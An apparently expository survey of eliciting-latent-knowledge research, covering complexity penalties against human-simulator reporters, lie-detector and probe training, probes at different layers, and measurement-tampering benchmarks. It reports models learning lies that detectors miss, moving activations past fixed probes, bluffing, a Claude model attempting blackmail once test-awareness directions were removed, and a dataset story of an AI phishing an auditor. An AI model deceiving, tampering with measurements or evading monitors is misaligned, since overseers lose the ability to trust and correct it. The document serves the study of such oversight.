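A direct translator depends on details of one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which gives gibberish with a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video and works with any predictor that stores the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding this penalty to one on complexity or computation time:

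log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person, given what the predictor forecasts. Nobody can count all such predictors, so the pseudocode estimates how easy it is to find one that is simpler than the real one. Let θ₀ stand for the real predictor's parameters, θ for those of an alternative, and r for the reporter's. C(θ, r) measures how implausible the reporter's answers are when it is attached to θ. Then

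L(θ) = C(θ, r) + ‖θ‖²

penalty = L(θ₀) − min L(θ) + ‖r‖²

The squares are a crude measure of complexity. The method searches for the minimum by gradient descent, starting from θ₀. The difference between the first two terms is how much more complex the real predictor is than consistency with this reporter requires. This difference should be large for a human simulator, because a much simpler predictor would also be consistent with that reporter.

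This requires a demanding test of plausibility, because if people only judge answers about videos the alternative predictor generates, the simplest consistent predictor is one that always predicts, with certainty, that nothing interesting happens. Christiano and colleagues would also check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to be where it was a moment ago.

A bad reporter can defeat the count by storing a description of the right predictor. It simulates a human when attached to that predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other, so it works with exactly one. The only protection is that storing the description makes the reporter more complex. The complexities in the next table are invented. The human model has a complexity of 50 and the translation 200, and each cell adds the predictor's excess complexity to the reporter's own.

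| Reporter | Predictor of complexity 1,000 | Predictor of complexity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 + 200 = 300 | 0 + 200 = 200 |
| Human simulator | 900 + 50 = 950 | 80 + 50 = 130 |
| Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 0 + 1,050 = 1,050 | 0 + 150 = 150 |

The penalty selects the direct translator by a wide margin with the complex predictor, but selects a human simulator with the simple one. In the pseudocode's version, memorising never helps, because the predictor adds at most its own complexity to the plain simulator's penalty, and the memorising reporter has to contain that complexity anyway. The penalty fails whenever the predictor and the human model together are simpler than the translation.

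Christiano and colleagues think a predictor can be that simple and still be large enough to defeat a penalty on time. A low-level model of physics may contain an enormous number of atoms that all follow the same few laws, and the Game of Life has three rules however large the grid is. A predictor that forecasts what people do may have to contain people, which would make it at least as complex as a human model. They argue that this human part gives neither kind of reporter an advantage, because both fully describe how people answer questions. They still see significant promise in this penalty for what they call the apparently typical case, in which the reporter is much less complex than the predictor.

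Developers would also try to shorten the translation. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, they could specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly. A search would then find the definition that fits everything else people know about diamonds, so developers would not have to write it out themselves. It is difficult to describe the permitted definitions in a way that excludes "whatever a viewer would call a diamond".

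Two contest entries extended the penalty to any reporter that developers could easily transform into one that works with many predictors. The extended penalty would apply to a reporter that memorises the predictor transparently, because developers could remove its check on the predictor and be left with a general human simulator. A reporter whose check was hidden well enough would still avoid the penalty.

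### Looking for a model of people

Calvin McCarter, who also received an honourable mention, proposed a detector that uses the reporter's activations. Developers first deliberately train a human simulator to predict how a person would answer a question and explain the answer. They then train a detector to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. They train the reporter both to answer the training questions correctly and to make the detector fail. McCarter hoped that disguising its answers would be easier for a reporter than simulating a human on real inputs without leaving any trace in its activations.

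Developers need to define the detector's target carefully, because a person's answers to the training questions are also the correct ones, and a detector that only looked for these answers would penalise honest reporters. The Alignment Research Center suggests using predictions that an honest reporter has no need to make, such as what a person would say when unsure or how confident he would be. Instead of training a detector, developers could measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

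The counterexample to all of these is again the obfuscated human simulator, which scrambles its computation. Unscrambling it can be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so access to its activations gives the detector no advantage. If simulating a human takes far less computation than direct translation, the simulator can use the difference for scrambling. The argument assumes that training finds the scrambled version. McCarter's second objective makes that more likely because it rewards every step toward scrambling.

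Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a related idea, examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond in the room after 10 minutes to probably still be there after 11. If the reporter is a direct translator, its answers for the two times might agree because two neurons in the predictor, one for each time, are strongly connected. If it is a human simulator, the explanation would include the reporter's own search for a consistent story. A reporter that invents a clever way to seem consistent might still have the wrong explanation. But Christiano and colleagues have no definition of this kind of explanation, and without one the idea can't be used in a loss.

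### Lie detectors in the labelling

The closest experiments on whether networks learn to evade detectors in practice use lie detectors on language models. As with a reporter, training can produce a model that answers honestly or one that merely passes the test. However, these experiments don't involve a human simulator, and the researchers know which responses are lies.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a scheme in which a lie detector helps people label training data, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. When the detector flags a response, an expensive labeller who prefers the truth reviews it. The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI system whether anything unusual has happened. The system's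 log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive response is that everything has been normal.

The detector is a logistic regression on the middle-layer activations of the original model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and replaced the labellers with a formula. They valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1, and a detected lie at −1. The formula converts the difference between two responses' values into the probability of preferring one to the other. It gives a 73% probability of preferring an undetected lie to the truth. For a detected lie against the truth, Cundy and Gleave report 5%, but these values give about 12%.

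They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, mainly with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces the highest-scoring ones. With GRPO, the model can therefore discover new ways to get a high score.

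With GRPO, the model lied in over 85% of its responses once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies in the data. In one set of 100 prompts, 8% of the responses were lies after GRPO with a detector that caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. With DPO, the model lied less than 25% of the time for realistic detectors, and the rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

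A simple calculation suggests that the GRPO models learned to evade the detector. Let p be the share of lies the detector catches. A model that lies without regard to the detector receives an average reward of 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if p is below one third. The GRPO models lied at much higher values of p, where indiscriminate lying would have earned less than honesty, so they must have found the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

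The outcome also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, a penalty that increases as the model's responses become less like those of a reference model, here one fine-tuned on the preferred responses. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of responses, but with a strong penalty the share of lies fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

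Many of the successful lies scored below the detector's threshold but clearly above truthful responses, so developers could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the *original* model's activations, not on those of the model in training. The model could therefore evade the detector only by choosing different words, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn to scramble its activations as in ARC's counterexample.

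In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. They set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a model with one billion parameters and 14% from the largest model. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies, at most 1% of responses could have been undetected lies, even if the model always lied. The detector's catch rate on the original data was therefore a poor guide to its catch rate on the lies that training selected.

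They also tested the case where developers have no labelled lies for the task, which is closer to the situation in the SmartVault. Detectors trained on two other datasets let through about as many lies as the usual detector, but raised far more false alarms. At a setting that catches 90% of lies, the usual detector flagged 0.3% of truthful responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, another family of models. The transferred detectors flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At the highest of these rates, developers would send two thirds of truthful responses for expensive review, which is little better than reviewing every response.

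Training the detector on text written by other models had a similar effect. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied such a detector to an 8-billion-parameter model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at its more sensitive settings. They recommend training detectors on the same kind of text as the model. They also point out that a monitor that reads only the text would do better than one that reads activations, because every lie in this dataset contradicts something in the prompt. That alternative isn't available to someone watching a doctored video, who has no such text to check.

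### Detectors in the loss itself

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that put much more direct pressure on activations. The researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as dishonesty from a model's activations, and let gradient descent adjust the model to lower the probe's score. They give the model no other training signal for honesty. For a single probe, the loss is

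average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL

Here h is the activation at one response token, z(h) is the probe's score (positive when the probe detects dishonesty), and β is the weight of a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The first part is zero once every token is on the honest side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1.

The result depended on whether the researchers updated the probe. When they left it fixed, the model quickly learned to move its activations across the probe's boundary while keeping the unwanted behaviour. When they kept updating the probe to fit the model's current activations, the behaviour itself changed. Qwen3-14B became more honest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. The researchers chose the version with the highest MASK score among those that kept at least 95% of their general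 ability, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is.

After training, a fresh linear probe could detect dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model, so here the model didn't learn to scramble the information, even though the loss rewarded it for evading the probe. This is evidence against the worry that training on a detector always ruins it. However, the researchers had labelled examples of honest and dishonest responses, and used the same examples each time they updated the probe. In the vault, nobody can label the thefts that matter most, and a probe updated only on thefts that people can recognise might gradually come to detect only those.

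The same method also made a model less harmful, but the model often reinterpreted dangerous requests rather than refusing them. For instance, it treated a question about explosives as one about cooking. The probe determined which activations the model had to avoid, but not what the model should do instead.

Other researchers use probe scores as rewards, so that gradients do not pass through the probe. Goodfire, a company, reduced a model's false statements this way and reports in *Features as Rewards* that the probe still works as a monitor afterwards. The design of the probe seems to matter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers monitors for models that exploit flaws in how developers score them. In early experiments, the scores of some simple probes depended heavily on an irrelevant property of the responses, and the probes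 stopped working as training changed that property. The researchers switched to a design that picks out the most suspicious parts of a response and combines them into one score.

A detector can also become unreliable when nobody trains against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff when it can't derive an answer from the information it has. Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe to tell derivable problems from underivable ones, with any score above zero counting as derivable. In runs where the model's honesty later collapsed, the old probe still gave the derivable problem a higher score in roughly 90% to 99% of pairs, but all the scores had shifted. In the runs on the easier problems, underivable ones now scored between 2 and 13 on average. A developer who kept the original cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs. Setting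 a new cutoff requires some problems known to be underivable, which in the vault would mean some thefts that people already know about.

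## Probes at different depths of a language model

A penalty on late reads helps only if the predictor computes what is true before it computes what a viewer will believe. Researchers can roughly check whether trained networks follow this order by studying language models. A language model can produce a false statement while its activations contain the correct answer, so researchers can look for the depth at which each appears.

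### Training a probe at one layer

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads a token's list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds its results to that token's list. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for each possible next token.

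To train a probe at layer 12, researchers run many labelled statements through the model and record the 4,096 numbers that each statement produces at its last token after that layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded list, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The layers after layer 12 don't affect h, so the probe resembles the heads that Christiano and colleagues would attach to the layers of a predictor.

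Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give false answers on cue. The models answer correctly when a question contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 62 as the answer to 37 + 15. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight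 base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets.

They then trained probes at every layer on Alice's questions alone. The model answers these questions correctly, so a probe can fit the labels by tracking either the correct answer or the model's output, just as the direct translator and the human simulator can both fit the training data. Bob's questions show which one a probe tracks, because the model's output on them is often wrong.

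In the early layers, the probes found little signal of any kind. In the middle layers, they usually still gave the correct answer to Bob's questions, even though none of his questions were in their training data. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's false output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing on Alice's questions is at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, this rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88.

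At the layers this rule picks, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned the correct answers. A harder test is closer to the vault situation, where people can label only the easy cases. When trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, which closed about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. More capable base models gave better results.

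The late layers still contain the truth. A probe on the final layer, when trained with correct labels for Bob's questions, could recover the answers to the hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice's. The late layers seem to contain both the truth and the output the model is about to give, so a probe trained on examples where the two agree may learn to track either. Keeping the probe out of those layers made it more likely to track the truth, which is decent evidence for the idea behind the late-read penalty.

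Mallen and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with less encouraging results. They trained probes to predict Bob's mistakes on Bob's questions and tested them on Alice's. These probes didn't switch to the model's output either, so Bob's answers are available in the middle layers even when the model is about to answer correctly. If a reporter's training labels contained Bob's mistakes, it could learn them from the same depth at which another reporter learns to report the truth, and a penalty on depth would not distinguish the two reporters.

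Comparing results across datasets doesn't support the idea that the probes succeed because the model works out the truth on the way to Bob's mistaken answer, though the comparison is crude because the datasets differ in many other ways. If that were the reason, we would expect better results on the arithmetic datasets, where the natural way to get Bob's answer is to work out the true result and then change a digit. In several other datasets, Bob uses a shortcut that doesn't involve the truth, such as looking for positive words in a review. But in the easy-to-hard test, an ordinary logistic regression probe closed between 51% and 74% of the gap on the five arithmetic datasets, compared with 82% to 90% on the ones about reviews, implied sentences and hemispheres. It closed only 43% on science questions.

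The method used to train a probe, like its depth, can keep it from following the output. Two of the methods in the study use few or no labels and look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. They rarely followed the output at any depth, but they closed only 54% of the gap in the easy-to-hard test. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's, this fell to 15% for one method and 36% for the other. Both methods were also very sensitive to wording. On one base model, varying the phrasing of the questions cut their scores from around 60% to almost zero, while the logistic regression probe's score rose slightly.

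Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It takes the outputs of the probes at all layers, learns the pattern they form on Alice's easy questions, and flags any question that produces an unusual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The name "Bob" probably does not fully explain this result, because the detector did clearly worse on the three datasets where Bob's behaviour differed least from Alice's, even though the name appears in those too.

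The more serious limitation is that a human simulator has no equivalent of the name, because it uses the same method on every question. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could always use a mechanism whose answers differ from the truth only where people can't check, and that their experiments don't focus on this case. They also considered whether what persists in every context is the belief of some typical speaker. Alice's questions can distinguish that belief from the truth only if the typical speaker is wrong about some of them.

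### False examples in the prompt

Quirky models learn their mistakes in fine-tuning, but a prompt can also lead an ordinary model into error. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) filled prompts with wrongly labelled examples. A model might read that tomatoes, garlic and kale are sports, then have to classify a beet. Models repeated the pattern of mistakes more often as the number of examples grew.

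Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to see the answer forming. It applies the model's final step to the activations from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The logit lens involves no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the wrong feature from labels. It also reads a direction that the model uses to produce its output.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. After a "critical layer", accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models tested. When the examples were wrong, stopping early gave better answers than running the whole model.

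They also removed the late layers outright and measured average accuracy over 14 datasets, in per cent:

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The improvement is large only for GPT-J, where it closes about 42% of the gap between correct and wrong examples. It is small for the other two models, given standard errors of about 1.5 points.

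In GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads in late layers look up the labels of similar items in the prompt and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads reduced the gap by 39% on average, with little loss of accuracy on correct examples, while removing five random heads did not have this effect. The falsehood appears in late layers because that is where the model copies it from the prompt.

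However, that mechanism is quite specific to wrong examples. The early layers probably contain something like the model's default answer. That default is correct for classifying vegetables, but it might be false when the question involves a popular misconception, and then the early answer would be false too. The early answers also depended on the labels having their ordinary meanings. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a dataset of film reviews, stopping early no longer beat guessing. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets even when every example was correct, so a better answer at an earlier layer doesn't show that the model later replaced the truth with a lie.

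### How early is too early?

Later work casts doubt on the safety of reading from the earliest layer where a probe succeeds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, systematically classifying true sentences as false and false ones as true.

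A probe that measured only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. It would give the first sentence a high score because Paris and France belong together, and the second a low score because Paris and Australia don't, even though the second sentence is true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence.

Suppose developers trained a reporter on the first type alone and penalised it for depth. The penalty would push it towards layer 4, where it would fit the training data almost perfectly but be wrong about nearly every negation. The rule proposed by Mallen and colleagues would also select layer 4. Adding negated sentences to the training set would solve this problem, because the probe at layer 4 would then get many training questions wrong. But developers must know which variations to add, and in the vault the variation that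 matters may be a kind of tampering nobody has thought of.

Choosing the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group, doesn't remove the danger. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses this criterion and selects layer 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found that the model is still in transition around that layer, where the direction that reverses under negation and the one that doesn't each account for about a third of the variation related to truth.

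The right depth also depends on the question. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic, such as whether 37 + 15 = 52, became accurate at much later layers than probes for simple facts. The same was true of sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. With only two cities, probes succeeded at earlier layers, presumably because the model can compare two facts without counting. A probe trained on the five-city version reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the information was there, but a probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city sentences.

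This is a problem for a reporter that must read the same layer for every question. It is less of a problem if the penalty lets the reporter read as deeply as each question requires, but the reporter would still need to learn when to read deeper, and the counting result suggests that training on easy questions may not teach it this.

Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a statement also changed the direction in which the probes found truth. For simple facts, the old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with what the models went on to say, so these experiments show when truth becomes readable, but not whether it does so before the output. The truth probes in *DePass* (2025) have the same limitation. Their accuracy on Llama and Qwen models rose with depth and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

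### Deception probes on unfamiliar text

Deception probes have similar difficulties. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but severe failures when the text differs from the training data. Training on a wider range of writing styles raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen, in models of 4 and 27 billion parameters. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from narrow training data rather than an inherent limit of probes.

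Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss most cases if its threshold is set to allow few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agents' runs that contained falsification. When the threshold flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

The agents ran on Gemini, but that probe used activations from layer 27 of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. Such a probe can detect signs of falsification in the text, but it has no access to anything Gemini computed and did not write down. Its position is much like that of a person watching the vault's video, and using an earlier layer of GLM-4.7-Flash would not change this.

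Some current detectors read several depths instead of looking for the best one. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) all read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The results of Mallen and colleagues suggest one reason to keep the late layers, since disagreement between a middle probe and a late one may be a sign that the output has departed from the truth. A strict penalty on late reads would prevent this comparison.

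### Intermediate results in the order of computation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides the best evidence that depth corresponds to steps of reasoning. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the activations would change the probability of each word now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand texts. The lens then turns a particular activation into a list of words the model is more likely to output because of it, even if it doesn't output them.

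In about the first third of the models' layers, the lens shows almost nothing intelligible. From roughly 38% to 92% of the depth, it shows abstract concepts and intermediate results. In the last few layers, it instead shows the word the model is about to produce.

Within the middle region, intermediate results appear in the order the calculation uses them. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only near the end. For a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", it showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in two of the three models and 54% in the smallest.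 Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself. Because the swaps are interventions, they show that the intermediate result helps cause the answer.

Some intermediate results concern things a model might leave out of its output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. While the model was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply didn't mention the search results and described invented research progress instead. A reporter with access to these layers could have given the user information that the reply left out.

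In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. Without intervention, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The information about the scenario therefore affected what the model did and was available before the output.

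Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also recovered information a model withheld, in an earlier experiment reported in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and found the word with the logit lens and related tools. Methods that used only the model's text also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that access to the layers was necessary.

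The Jacobian lens also misses a lot, never capturing more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the early layers may look empty partly because the lens fails there. More importantly for ELK, a model can use a fact without putting it in the word-like form the lens reads. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. The numbers appeared when Claude was asked how long the lines were. If a predictor handled a rigged camera as automatically as Claude handles line breaks, a reporter that read only these word-like representations could miss the tampering.

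Results from another tool, the tuned lens, suggest a problem for the late-read penalty. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to skip that step and predict the output directly. So a decoder trained to match the output can often guess it before the model has finished working it out. This is similar to ARC's early-belief counterexample.

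### From layers to causal order

Layer number is only a rough guide to causal order, even where truth becomes readable at an earlier layer than the output. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers and usually leaves much of the earlier content in place. A probe at layer 30 may therefore be reading information that was added at layer 10, and a penalty based on layer number would count 20 layers that the probe didn't need. A probe can also find a fact in the middle layers that the model never uses. When Mallen and colleagues reversed the activations along their probes' directions, the effect on the output was relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes were most reliable. They suggest that the models may work poorly with altered activations, but the result doesn't show how much the output depends on what the probes found.

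Layer depth corresponds even less closely to the amount of prior computation when a model reads its own writing. By the time a model with 32 layers reads the 500th token of its answer, it has run 500 complete passes, each feeding its output into the next. An activation at layer 12 for that token therefore comes after 500 × 32 + 12 = 16,012 layers of computation. If the model wrote a false conclusion a hundred tokens earlier, even the first layer can contain information about it. A penalty for reading from late in the computation would have to count all the earlier passes. This hardly matters for most of the probes above, which were trained on short statements or questions.

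Another difference is that the vault's predictor ends with a video, which the human simulator still has to interpret, while a language model's false answer is already a claim. That answer states Bob's opinion directly, and Bob's rule is often simpler than the truth. So a probe that finds the correct answer before the model gives a false one has avoided a different failure from the one ARC had in mind. The human simulator interprets the video inside the reporter, so probing the model's layers cannot show how much computation that takes compared with translation.

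## Experiments on tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that come closest to the SmartVault. They trained language models to predict several measurements of a single outcome, then tried to turn each model into a detector for cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad.

### Real and fake positives

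Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted set, people understand the events well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement agrees with the outcome. The untrusted set covers a wider and harder range of events. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. Developers see the measurements in both sets but don't know the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

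Such a split could arise if developers first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning to get better results. People understand the imitated actions but may not understand the ones learned later. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into fixed datasets instead of training an AI to tamper.

A detector's score is its Real vs Fake AUROC, the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A detector that only repeats the measurements gets 0.5.

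### Four datasets

Each text in the diamond dataset is a short Python program. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run code that may change the list or the program around it. Three commands then print the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two functions so that the vault always appears to contain something shiny called a diamond. The robber then takes the real diamond. The dataset has eight versions, each with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

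The second dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 in which an AI has to earn a certain profit. An auditor will check the bank's website, phone the bank and go through the transactions. GPT-4 predicts the result of each check and whether the money will really be there, so the dataset's truth labels are a model's judgments. In one fake positive, an AI that has to earn $5 billion in two months plans to copy the bank's website, send the auditor to the copy with a phishing email, and fake the voices of its invented customers.

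The text-properties dataset is much more contrived. Each input has a passage and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as "if the tone is technical, add hopeful and happy anticipation". The last rule always adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The outcome is whether the last rule's condition holds, and the measurements are whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. One fake positive starts from a patent for an engine part. The last rule applies only to passages that contain an example, which the patent doesn't, but three other rules add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film.

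In the function-correctness dataset, the outcome is whether a program does what its description requires, and the measurements are its test results. One program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first. It still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

### Training the detectors

All the probe-based detectors start from the same kind of predictor:

1. Add a placeholder to the text for each measurement, and use the last position for the question of whether all the measurements are positive.
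2. Fine-tune a language model on both sets to predict the measurements at these positions.
3. Freeze the model and record its last-layer activations at the last position.
4. Train a new linear probe on these activations, using one of the sets of labels in the table below.
5. Test the probe on real and fake positives that were not in the training data.

| Probe | Training examples | Distinction in the labels |
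|---|---|---|
| Trusted probe | Trusted set | All measurements positive, or not |
| Evidence of tampering | Trusted set, plus untrusted examples whose measurements disagree | Measurements agree, or disagree |
| Dirtiness | Positive examples from both sets | Trusted, or untrusted |
| Concept erasure | Trusted set, with one direction removed from the activations | All measurements positive, or not |

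The evidence probe relies on failed tampering. If a robber fools two sensors and forgets the third, the measurements disagree, and developers can see this without knowing the true outcome. Roger and colleagues hope the predictor represents successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering, so that a probe trained on failures also detects successes. The dirtiness probe relies on fake positives being stranger than real ones, even though both come from the untrusted set.

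Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model. It trains the individual measurement predictions on every example, but trains the "all positive" prediction without the untrusted positives. Suppose the predictor has one internal variable for the diamond, which affects all three measurements, and separate variables for each kind of tampering. Training should then connect the "all positive" output to the diamond rather than the tampering. (One sentence in the paper says that the method leaves out the negatives, but the formula and the appendix leave out the positives, which fits this argument.)

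This explanation is probably wrong for the diamond dataset. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 there, but a simpler version that dropped the untrusted positives altogether scored 0.90. Training on the individual measurements of those examples, which the explanation requires, therefore did not improve the score.

Roger and colleagues compare these methods with two baselines. One fine-tunes the model to predict measurements on the trusted set alone, and the other does so on both sets. As a ceiling, they train a linear probe on the predictor's activations using the true outcomes of untrusted examples, which real developers would not have.

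### The scores of 2023

The evidence probe did best on three of the four datasets. The second column below gives the predictor's own AUROC for predicting whether all measurements would be positive.

| Dataset | Predictor's AUROC | Best method | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.93 | Evidence probe, 0.93 | Accounts differ |
| Stories | 0.91 | Evidence probe | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
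| Text properties | 0.75 | Evidence probe | Well below |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | Simple baselines | Large gap |

On the diamond dataset, the dirtiness probe came next, with an AUROC of 0.91. The paper's results section says that no method comes close to the ceiling, but its summary table and discussion say that several nearly match it. The evidence probe's AUROC of about 0.93 is at most 0.07 below the ceiling, since an AUROC can't exceed 1, but the probe ranks a fake positive above a real one in about 7% of pairs.

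Developers also need to choose a cutoff score without any labelled thefts. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the untrusted positives and treated the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of fake positives, and let through 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. Choosing a cutoff this way might be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could produce several clusters of scores.

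These scores come from models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how the same methods would perform on current models. The diamond result also has a more basic limitation, which is that it is unclear whether the predictor works out where the diamond is before it predicts the measurements. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the models predicted the measurements almost as well, and the detectors' scores were similar. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly finding patterns that don't depend on knowledge of Python.

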